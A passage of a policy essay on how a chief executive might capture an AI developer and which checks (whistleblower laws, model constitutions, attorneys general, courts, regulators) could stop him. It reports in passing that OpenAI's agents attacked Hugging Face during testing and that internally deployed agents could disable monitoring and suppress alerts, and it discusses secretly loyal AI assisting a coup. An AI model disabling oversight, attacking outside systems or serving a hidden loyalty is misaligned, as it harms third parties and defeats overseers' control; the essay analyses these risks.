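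Coxon revealed very little that was secret. He told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. His closest remark to inside information, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, was that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic, which is a good sign of the company's tolerance for dissent, at least about a risk that the company itself publicizes.

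Politicians responded within days. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* described a broader reaction than earlier staff warnings had drawn, including from members of Congress who rarely join debates about AI. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it.

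Coxon had reached a huge audience, but he could not make anyone in it act, and the momentum then met resistance in Washington. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the Speaker of the House said legislation couldn't be rushed, and that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". The House had one week left before recessing until after the midterm elections.

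An employee who discovered a capture under way would have more concrete evidence to disclose, such as usage records or a secret set of training instructions. Publishing it would probably breach her contract, so she would need to know what the law allows her to disclose.

### What a worker may report, and to whom

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
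| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learned of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the press only in some circumstances |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior |

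SB 53 protects fewer people than it is reputed to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law probably covers a safety researcher but may not cover an engineer on another team who happens to discover the chief executive's private project. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer if she reported a suspected crime.

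The subject matter is narrow too. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. A chief executive who keeps the strongest model for himself does not obviously fit any of these categories. But the act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. If his private use broke the company's published rules, a covered employee would have a breach to report.

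The act's most useful provision for stopping a capture requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. Developers must pass each report to officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone accused in the report. Independent directors can therefore learn of an allegation without the chief executive's help. However, a quarter may be too long to wait, and the channel does little good if the directors are the chief executive's friends.

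SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The executive whom OpenAI fired in January probably could not have used this rule, because a product's danger to children is not a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and even shareholders. Workers may report to a public authority without telling the company first, and they may go public if the authorities fail to act or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But most of the staff who would witness a capture work in the United States, where they would struggle to rely on the directive. The AI Act also mainly regulates models that companies offer in Europe, so a model that a developer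 uses only internally may fall largely outside it.

The federal bill would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Under the bill, workers could report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger even if the company had broken no other law, which would address part of the 2024 complaint. They would have six years to bring a claim.

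The bill offers no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud. An engineer who learns that a chief executive lied to shareholders about who controls a model therefore has a clearer legal path than one who learns that the executive endangered the public, and might also receive a large payment.

### The automation argument

Forethought's researchers think AI will weaken the power people have because they can refuse to cooperate. If they are right, an AI developer's staff will be less able to constrain its leaders in this way.

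1. A leader who wants to use the company for private ends needs many people's work, and they can refuse.
2. AI systems will take over most of that work.
3. The systems will follow the leader's instructions where people would have refused.

If all three hold, employees who threaten to leave no longer threaten much.

Tom Davidson illustrated the first premise in his AXRP interview with the example of Ghana, where officers who had seized power eventually handed it back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how they governed, and the country could not function well without those people. He added that anyone gathering power today has to give supporters a justification they can accept, which limits how openly that person can act. Similarly, a chief executive must tell his engineers why nobody else may use the strongest model, and the explanation has to hold up when they discuss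 it with each other.

The premise that a leader needs many people's cooperation is weaker for a company than for a country. Taking private control of a model might need only a dozen engineers with the right access, and a leader could choose them carefully. The rest of the staff could stop him only if they found out, so disclosure matters more than the number of people he depends on.

How the second premise affects a walkout depends on whether the staff's tasks depend on one another. If the tasks are independent, a company that loses its whole staff loses only the share of its output that AI can't produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the work, that is a tenth, which a leader could tolerate. But research tasks depend on one another. If AI can do nine of a project's ten steps, the project still stops when the people who do the tenth leave. Staff could then keep most of their power until AI can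 do nearly every step, and lose it quickly when AI masters the last few.

The few staff still needed once AI does most of the work would each have more power, but they would be easier to manage as a group. A leader can't buy the loyalty of two thousand researchers, but he could buy the loyalty of twenty by making them very rich. A threat to resign works only if the leader can't manage without that person for as long as it takes to find a replacement, whether human or AI.

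Even if AI does all the research, a single person who can still read the records can report what she sees. To prevent disclosure, a leader would also have to remove the people who can read them. Forethought notes that AI could let a small group develop weapons without any human staff who might blow the whistle. Inside a company, the equivalent is using AI to replace the people who review how the models are used.

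The third premise needn't hold for every system. When Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as varied as people, Davidson replied that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of them to be secretly loyal, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of the second premise. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Axios reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The share of code can be higher because a person can decide what to build and let a model write it.

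Claude did the work behind the 26 per cent figure under human supervision, so people could still have stopped it. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and those models may judge their own contribution badly. The company also had an interest in a high figure, since it filed to sell shares less than six weeks later and impressive automation helps to attract buyers. Two measurements six months apart are also weak evidence about the next six months. Even so, only a very large error could account for the whole rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

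OpenAI's evidence suggests that people remain necessary for longer tasks. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The figure excludes failed tasks, which presumably needed people even more. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

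A walkout at either company in late 2026 would therefore still do severe damage. But an average across all research can hide how much AI does of the jobs that matter most for capture. If AI led only a tenth of the research but did all the monitoring of internal deployment, staff could halt the company's progress and still not know what its leader was doing. Neither company's headline figure counts that work separately.

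### Models that refuse

If AI systems replace staff who might have refused an order, developers could train the systems to refuse such orders. Forethought recommends rules against AI systems helping with coups. It also recommends that systems doing AI research refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a hidden loyalty into another model.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It instructs Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. In the version published in January 2026, the company shares Forethought's worry that AI could make other people's cooperation unnecessary, and it wants Claude to refuse where those people could have. The company wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether that power remains subject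 to real checks, and whether the person is acting openly. It forbids Claude from helping with the most extreme seizures of power, whatever the argument for doing so.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions. The most basic rules come first, and no later instruction from a user, a business customer or OpenAI itself can override them. The company also promises not to let its models undermine human autonomy or people's participation in civic life. An executive who types an improper order into a chat window should therefore be unable to override the basic rules, and would have to change the document and retrain the model to do so.

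A chief executive might be able to get around an AI's refusals, because the company's leadership writes the documents that set out how its models should behave and can rewrite them. The leadership may not need to rewrite anything, because Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized ones do not fully fit it. Developers may also keep versions without the usual refusals for research and testing. Forethought treats access to such models as a security problem and says the defences must hold against senior executives, which is harder than stopping outsiders.

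Claude's instructions also make it a weaker check than a determined employee. It may refuse to take part, but Anthropic does not want it to deceive its developer, sabotage work, or resist shutdown or retraining, even if the company's own leaders are behaving very badly. For now, the constitution also rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. Claude would therefore be among the 90 per cent in Davidson's example that do nothing, and the leader can retrain it until it complies.

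Anthropic sets these limits because a model that resists correction whenever it distrusts its developer would be dangerous if its judgement were poor, and because an illegitimate seizure of power can be hard to recognize. If OpenAI's employees had asked a model to help with their letter in November 2023, it would have had to decide whether they or the directors were acting properly, probably with less evidence than either group had. A careful leader could also split a plan to seize power into small tasks that each look like ordinary work.

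The rules have some value while people still train the models. Changing a model's instructions leaves traces that engineers can notice, and they can compare the instructions they find with a published document. This protection fades if AI systems carry out the training too, unless those systems refuse to weaken their successors. Each generation would then have to protect the next, and one compromised model could end that protection for all later generations.

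A developer could make these rules harder to change by requiring board approval for any new version and by giving people outside the chief executive's control the means to confirm which version a model was trained on. The chief executive would then need accomplices again, though directors who owe him their seats might agree to help.

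## Regulators, attorneys general and courts

A chief executive may be able to choose friendly directors and rewrite the rules his company's models follow, but he does not appoint the attorney general of California or a federal judge. Public authorities can make witnesses testify under oath, and managers who defy a court order risk fines or jail. But each authority acts under particular laws, most of which concern dangerous products, deceived customers or misused charitable money. None of these laws makes it an offence to escape a board's control.

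### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

California and Delaware have unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controls the company. A charity's beneficiaries have no votes, so the state acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Neither has this role at Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, because no charity controls them.

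OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business entirely. It dropped that plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose the reorganization that replaced it. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) published a signed memorandum containing Bonta's conditions.

Several conditions give Bonta's office information that it might otherwise need a subpoena to get. Senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change in the company's mission, or a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts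 to examine such a plan at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also notify him before it materially changes the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release.

These promises are enforceable in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. If management released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, Bonta could ask a judge to enforce the memorandum and would probably not have to prove that the model was dangerous. That makes the memorandum stronger than a safety policy, which management can usually rewrite.

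The memorandum still leaves a determined leader some freedom to act. Bonta gets notice of a plan but cannot veto it, so he would have three weeks to find legal grounds for stopping one he disliked. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The company's board decides which of its own members are independent. The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers train the directors who sit on both boards to put the mission first. No clause deals with who may use an unreleased model, or requires the board to tell Bonta why it has kept or dismissed a chief executive.

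Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of any company incorporated there, including Anthropic and Alphabet, if the company has abused its powers. But revocation would punish thousands of employees and shareholders for one person's conduct, so a judge would be very reluctant to order it.

### The first year

When OpenAI made the deal, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* criticized OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years. OpenAI dissolved the last of these, the Preparedness team, shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

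Neither change clearly breaks the agreement. The memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere doesn't alter the directors' duty. The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team, so a leader could weaken the people who inform the committee without changing the committee's powers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued on 16 November. His main argument, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), is that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because it knowingly developed advanced models without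 the necessary safeguards. He also accuses the company of unfair competition, which in California includes deceiving the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from the risky ones.

OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. The company said it had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

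Bonta could bring public nuisance and unfair competition claims against any developer, whether or not a charity controls it. These claims also let him address models that no customer has used. The attack happened during testing, and the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If a judge ordered OpenAI to keep usage records that nobody inside the company could alter, the order would guard against secret misconduct by executives as well as misbehavior by models.

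But Bonta's complaint is about unsafe work, which he blames on the company's culture. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the attack was one of 80 known incidents and resulted from putting growth ahead of safety. Bonta would have a much weaker nuisance case if a chief executive used a well-secured model for his own ends without harming anyone outside the company.

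Bonta also wrote that the full extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because the company had not been transparent. As a plaintiff, he has an incentive to say this. But he had been entitled to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers for a year, so if he is right, an official can have regular access to a company's leaders and still learn little about what its models are doing.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on the public, especially children, and personally named Sam Altman as a defendant. PPC Land (2026) reported ten claims and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Personal liability might make an executive more careful, since the company's money may not protect him. But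 Florida's claims are about how Altman sold a product, so if the state won, he could lose money and still run OpenAI.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the charity's purpose

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed that he had given the money to a nonprofit that would share its technology openly, and that they had turned the nonprofit into a closed business for private gain. His claims included breach of a charitable trust, fraud, and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit that should be returned. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He dropped the fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

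Musk first had to show that he had standing, the right to bring the claim. Charities would spend much of their money on lawyers if any member of the public could sue over their purpose, so the law reserves that right for a few people. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced the history of that right in a January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then extended the right to others with a special interest, such as trustees, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. In 2005, another court let a donor who had endowed a medical professorship sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to appoint someone qualified.

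Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk as a donor who could sue to enforce the purpose of his gifts if he had given the money for a specific purpose, even though he had given much of it through intermediary funds that legally owned it. Whether he had attached conditions to his gifts was a matter for trial. The same question had mattered in March 2025, when she ruled on his request to block OpenAI's conversion before the trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to block the conversion if the gifts had created a trust, but it was still in doubt whether they had.

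On 18 May 2026 the jury decided unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, leaving their merits undecided. The law allowed him three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that his claims failed because any harm had come before the respective cut-off dates, in August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that xAI was pursuing there in the summer is a separate case about trade secrets.

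Musk had asked the court for $150 billion, the reversal of the 2025 reorganization and Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's board had tried to remove Altman in 2023 and failed. Musk lost because he sued too late, so nobody knows whether Gonzalez Rogers would have granted any of his requests.

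Time limits are a particular problem when a leader gains power gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have understood the full extent until 2023. The jury didn't accept this. Musk was a co-founder, and Altman had sent him a term sheet for the new company in 2018. Most outsiders would know less than Musk did, but they would also have to choose between suing early on thin evidence and waiting until the deadline has passed. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, but Bonta had agreed not to oppose the reorganization and would have found it awkward to attack it a few months later.

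Musk's suit produced a fuller record than OpenAI's directors had in 2023, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The record includes Ilya Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal, the list of Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, and Brockman's private notes from 2017. In one of them, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk.

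The suit also depended on an unusual plaintiff, since few developers have a billionaire donor who has turned against them. Musk could afford years of litigation and owned a rival company that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. His motive doesn't make the documents less informative.

### Laws written for AI developers

Legislators have begun to write rules for the most capable models so that authorities can act without waiting for a donor to sue or a victim to complain. The table describes three of the main laws.

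| Law | In force | Main duties | Highest penalty | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Covered: the framework must address it, and the state receives summaries of the developer's risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register with a new state office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Covered, largely on California's model |
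| The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Document models; for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Uncertain for a model that the developer never offers in Europe |

Illinois has its own law, SB 315. California added two more in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the outside organizations that verify and audit AI systems.

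Suppose a chief executive in California reserves the company's strongest model for himself and orders staff to stop recording how he uses it. SB 53 doesn't forbid this in itself, but if the company's published framework promises to monitor all internal use, he has broken the framework and the attorney general can seek a fine. The act also forbids false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so he would risk breaking the law if he told the state that the monitoring continued.

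He could try to change the framework first, but the company would have to publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons. This disclosure might be the act's most useful effect, since journalists, shareholders and staff would see that the company had stopped monitoring somebody.

The fine itself would hardly trouble a leader who expects to gain lasting control of a powerful technology. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $1 million about every 35 minutes. A prosecutor could count several violations, but such a leader would treat even a large multiple of the fine as a business expense.

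The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules, has stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A fine of three per cent of turnover would be €1.5 billion for a company with annual turnover of €50 billion. But the rules generally apply only after a developer has put a model on the European market. According to the AI Act's preamble, models posing systemic risks should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could use this to justify examining internal use, but a developer could answer that a preamble can't extend the law.

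None of the three laws limits who may control a developer. New York's comes closest, because developers must disclose some information about their ownership when they register. That would identify a founder with a large stake, but not a chief executive who owns almost nothing and has filled the board with friends. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models does not include a leader's seizure of the company among the four risks that developers must always assess, which are help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

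Lawmakers could go further by giving regulators of AI developers powers like those that bank regulators have. In the United States, anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank must first notify its regulator, which can block the purchase if it finds the buyer's competence or integrity lacking. Regulators can also remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct and ban them from the industry. Similar powers over AI developers would let regulators act directly against the person in charge. But they would also let a government decide who may run a developer, which is one of the ways an outsider could capture it.

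### Federal agencies and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor* relayed a Reuters report that this was the first formal American enforcement investigation to focus on the dangers of autonomous agents. *OpenAI Report Card* recounts that the commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, on 14 October 2026. The commission wanted documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

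The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes bind an executive personally. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the commission ordered the chief executive to set up security programmes at companies he ran later. But its main authority is over unfair or deceptive business practices, so a secret project inside a developer would concern it mainly if the company had misled customers or put them at risk.

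The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act more directly against a leader. It polices what companies tell investors, and it can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. In 2018 the SEC accused Musk of misleading Tesla's shareholders about a plan to take the company private. He settled and gave up the chair of Tesla's board for three years, but remained chief executive.

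Anthropic and SpaceX have both sold shares to the public, so the SEC could act if either company's leader lied to investors about who controlled its models. The SEC would have to show that the statement was false or misleading and that it mattered to investors. SpaceX told its investors that Musk could not be removed without his own votes, and such disclosure protects a leader from this charge. OpenAI has been preparing to list its shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's history of business dealings with the company, and the House Oversight Committee has opened its own investigation.

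President Trump has favoured voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, with Brockman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. CBS News reported that the companies agreed to maintain what the accord calls "robust internal controls", overseen by an outside auditor and a board committee.

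The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as law. Its safeguards also depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. Zuckerberg can replace the directors on Meta's committee, and Musk can do the same at SpaceX. An auditor hired by management may hesitate to offend it. The accord could gain some force indirectly, because a company that advertises a safeguard but does not maintain it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission handles such deception. In the weeks after the signing, the pressure on developers came from agencies with legal powers, when the commission made demands in October and Bonta sued in November.

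### When the government is the threat

An authority strong enough to correct a developer's leader could also make the company serve the authority's own ends. The Defense Department clashed with Anthropic over this in early 2026.

The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, set a deadline and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems.

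The government argued that elected leaders, not a software supplier, should decide how to defend the country. It said that Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of weapons, and that a commander can't rely on a contractor who might object in the middle of an operation. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about the power of AI developers' leaders, because a chief executive who can decide which military operations go ahead has a great deal of power without being elected.

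Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. It argued that the department could buy from another company if it disliked the terms, but that the government had gone further and punished Anthropic for stating its position in public, in violation of the First Amendment.

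The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the military's control over its own purchases during an armed conflict.

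This was coercion rather than capture, because Anthropic kept its leaders and could go to court. Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal case. But the appeals court's decision suggests that judges may give a government wide latitude when it cites national security. A company that depended on military contracts might have given in before any judge heard the case.

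The threat to use the Defense Production Act is more worrying than the lost contracts. A government that could compel a developer to hand over a model without its usual limits would not need to replace the chief executive or any director. If it also kept the arrangement secret, the board might remain in office without knowing what the model was doing.

One response is to keep authority over developers divided. If a single federal office could inspect every developer and halt its work, a president who wanted a compliant company would need to control only that office. Controlling the federal courts, two state attorneys general and the European Commission at once is harder. But under divided authority, developers face overlapping demands, and each authority may assume that another is paying attention. Trump has been pushing against this division, and in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking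 state laws on AI safety.

### An independent office inside the company

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, has proposed giving people inside a developer some of the protections of a central banker. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) takes the Federal Reserve as a model. A president might want low interest rates before an election but cannot simply order them, because the Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on the securities it owns.

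Caputo contrasted this with OpenAI as it stood in October 2024. Its Preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, so the board relied on his appointees to tell it when he was wrong. The members rotated every year and had no protection against dismissal.

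He suggested that the board should have to approve these appointments, that members should be protected against removal, and that the company should fund their work with reserved money that did not depend on its growth. The office would report directly to the board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the board committees in the White House accord are attempts to create independence at board level. A board committee has more authority than a staff office, but it usually depends on management for information. Caputo's office would work inside the company every day and could tell the committee what management had left out. Each would be much weaker alone, because the office would lack the authority to do more than complain, and the committee, without its own staff, might never learn that there was something to decide.

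Caputo wrote about dangerous models, so the office he proposes would need a wider remit to guard against capture. Its staff would need to see the records of everyone who uses an unreleased model, including the chief executive, and any changes to the instructions the company trains its models on. Management may fairly object that more people could then leak or misuse the company's most valuable secrets. Caputo concedes that independent staff would slow decisions and use resources.

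Protection against removal also depends on the people who enforce it. Caputo gave the Federal Trade Commission as one example of an independent agency. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of its commissioners without accusing them of wrongdoing. OpenAI, by contrast, dissolved its whole Preparedness team, and a company that abolishes an office doesn't need a reason to dismiss anyone in it.

A developer could make such an office harder to abolish by promising an outside party to keep it. California's memorandum with OpenAI is a possible model, since OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's consent. A similar agreement could require the company to keep the office, fund it for several years and notify the attorney general before dismissing its head. The chief executive would then have to defend the dismissal to an official he did not appoint. Other developers could make the same promise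 by contract, but few would have much reason to, because no attorney general has the power over them that led OpenAI to negotiate.

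## How political leaders escape their checks: the theory

A chief executive who dissolves the team that reports on him to the board removes a check on his power, much as some elected presidents have done by weakening their courts. Political scientists have built simple mathematical models of how leaders succeed at this even when the people around them could stop them by acting together. The models concern rulers with armies, so some of their assumptions fit a company badly. They are still useful because directors and senior engineers, like generals and ministers, often can't be sure what the leader has done or whether anyone else will help them object.

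### Coups and takeovers

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines coups as illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to oust a sitting executive. Thailand's army carried one out in May 2014 and did not promise elections afterwards.

In an incumbent takeover, a leader who gained office lawfully stays in power and removes the limits on the office. Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency of Belarus in a competitive election in 1994. Bermeo counts him as having seized power unlawfully in 1995. In 1996, he used a referendum to give the presidency much wider powers.

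Lukashenka's takeover combined two methods that other leaders have used separately. One is the self-coup, a takeover in a single open and unlawful act. Bermeo calls it an executive coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, did this in April 1992, when he closed the congress with the army's support.

Executive aggrandizement is a takeover in which a leader weakens the checks on his power one by one. He often makes these changes lawfully, through a vote or a legal decree, so he can claim that the public wanted them. Bermeo's main example is Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey. In 2010 it won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and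 disciplines judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months.

Self-coups have become rare. Bermeo found five in democracies during the 1990s but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, while aggrandizement became more common. Aggrandizement is also harder to condemn. Some of Erdoğan's measures reduced the power of military and civilian elites who were not very democratic, and even his critics saw these measures as partly democratizing. Early opponents of such a leader may have to defend an institution that deserved reform.

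OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. For that reason the dismissal, which many people called a coup, doesn't fit Bermeo's definition of one, even allowing for the difference between a company and a state. Capturing a developer's leadership from within would be closer to an incumbent takeover, and probably to aggrandizement, since a chief executive could do most of it lawfully.

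### Why one insider waits for the others

Suppose a minister discovers that the president is breaking a limit on his office. She can resist or keep quiet. If she resists and enough others join her, she gains *b*. If too few join, she pays a cost *c*, such as her job or her freedom. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that enough others will join, and count keeping quiet as zero. She should resist if

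*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, so a failed rebel loses three times as much as a successful one gains. This is plausible if success only preserves what she already has. She should then resist only if *p* exceeds 0.75. A minister who thinks resistance has a 60 or 70 per cent chance of success should still keep quiet.

A minister deciding whether to resist the president must estimate the chance that her colleagues will resist too, and they are making the same calculation about her. If all of them put the chance at 60 per cent, nobody resists, and each concludes that caution was right. If all of them put it at 90 per cent, everybody resists and the president falls. The outcomes differ only because the ministers expect different things of one another, since the ministers, the president and the offence are the same in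 both cases.

A leader can also change the stakes. If he gives the minister a share of what he has taken, she has less to gain from stopping him. If *b* falls to 0.2 while *c* stays at 3, she needs to be about 94 per cent sure of her colleagues before she acts. Lowering the cost of failure reduces how sure she needs to be. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, a one-in-three chance of success is enough. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's employees in November 2023 lowered the cost of failure for them, although they were resisting the board rather than the chief executive.

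This rule assumes that the minister's own decision matters. If enough colleagues will resist without her, she can keep quiet and still benefit. The more people who could take the risk, the more tempting it is to leave it to others, so ten powerful allies may restrain a ruler less than three would. The overseers of an AI developer could have this problem too.

### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

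Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used a model to ask why any ruler respects citizens' rights. In the model, the ruler can stay in power as long as one of two groups of citizens supports him, but he falls if both resist. Any group that resists suffers losses in doing so.

The ruler's best strategy is to divide the groups that could remove him together. He takes property from group A and gives some of it to group B. Group A can't remove him alone, and group B would suffer losses by helping and would stop receiving A's property. If this happened only once, B would have no selfish reason to help, and the ruler would keep the rest of what he took.

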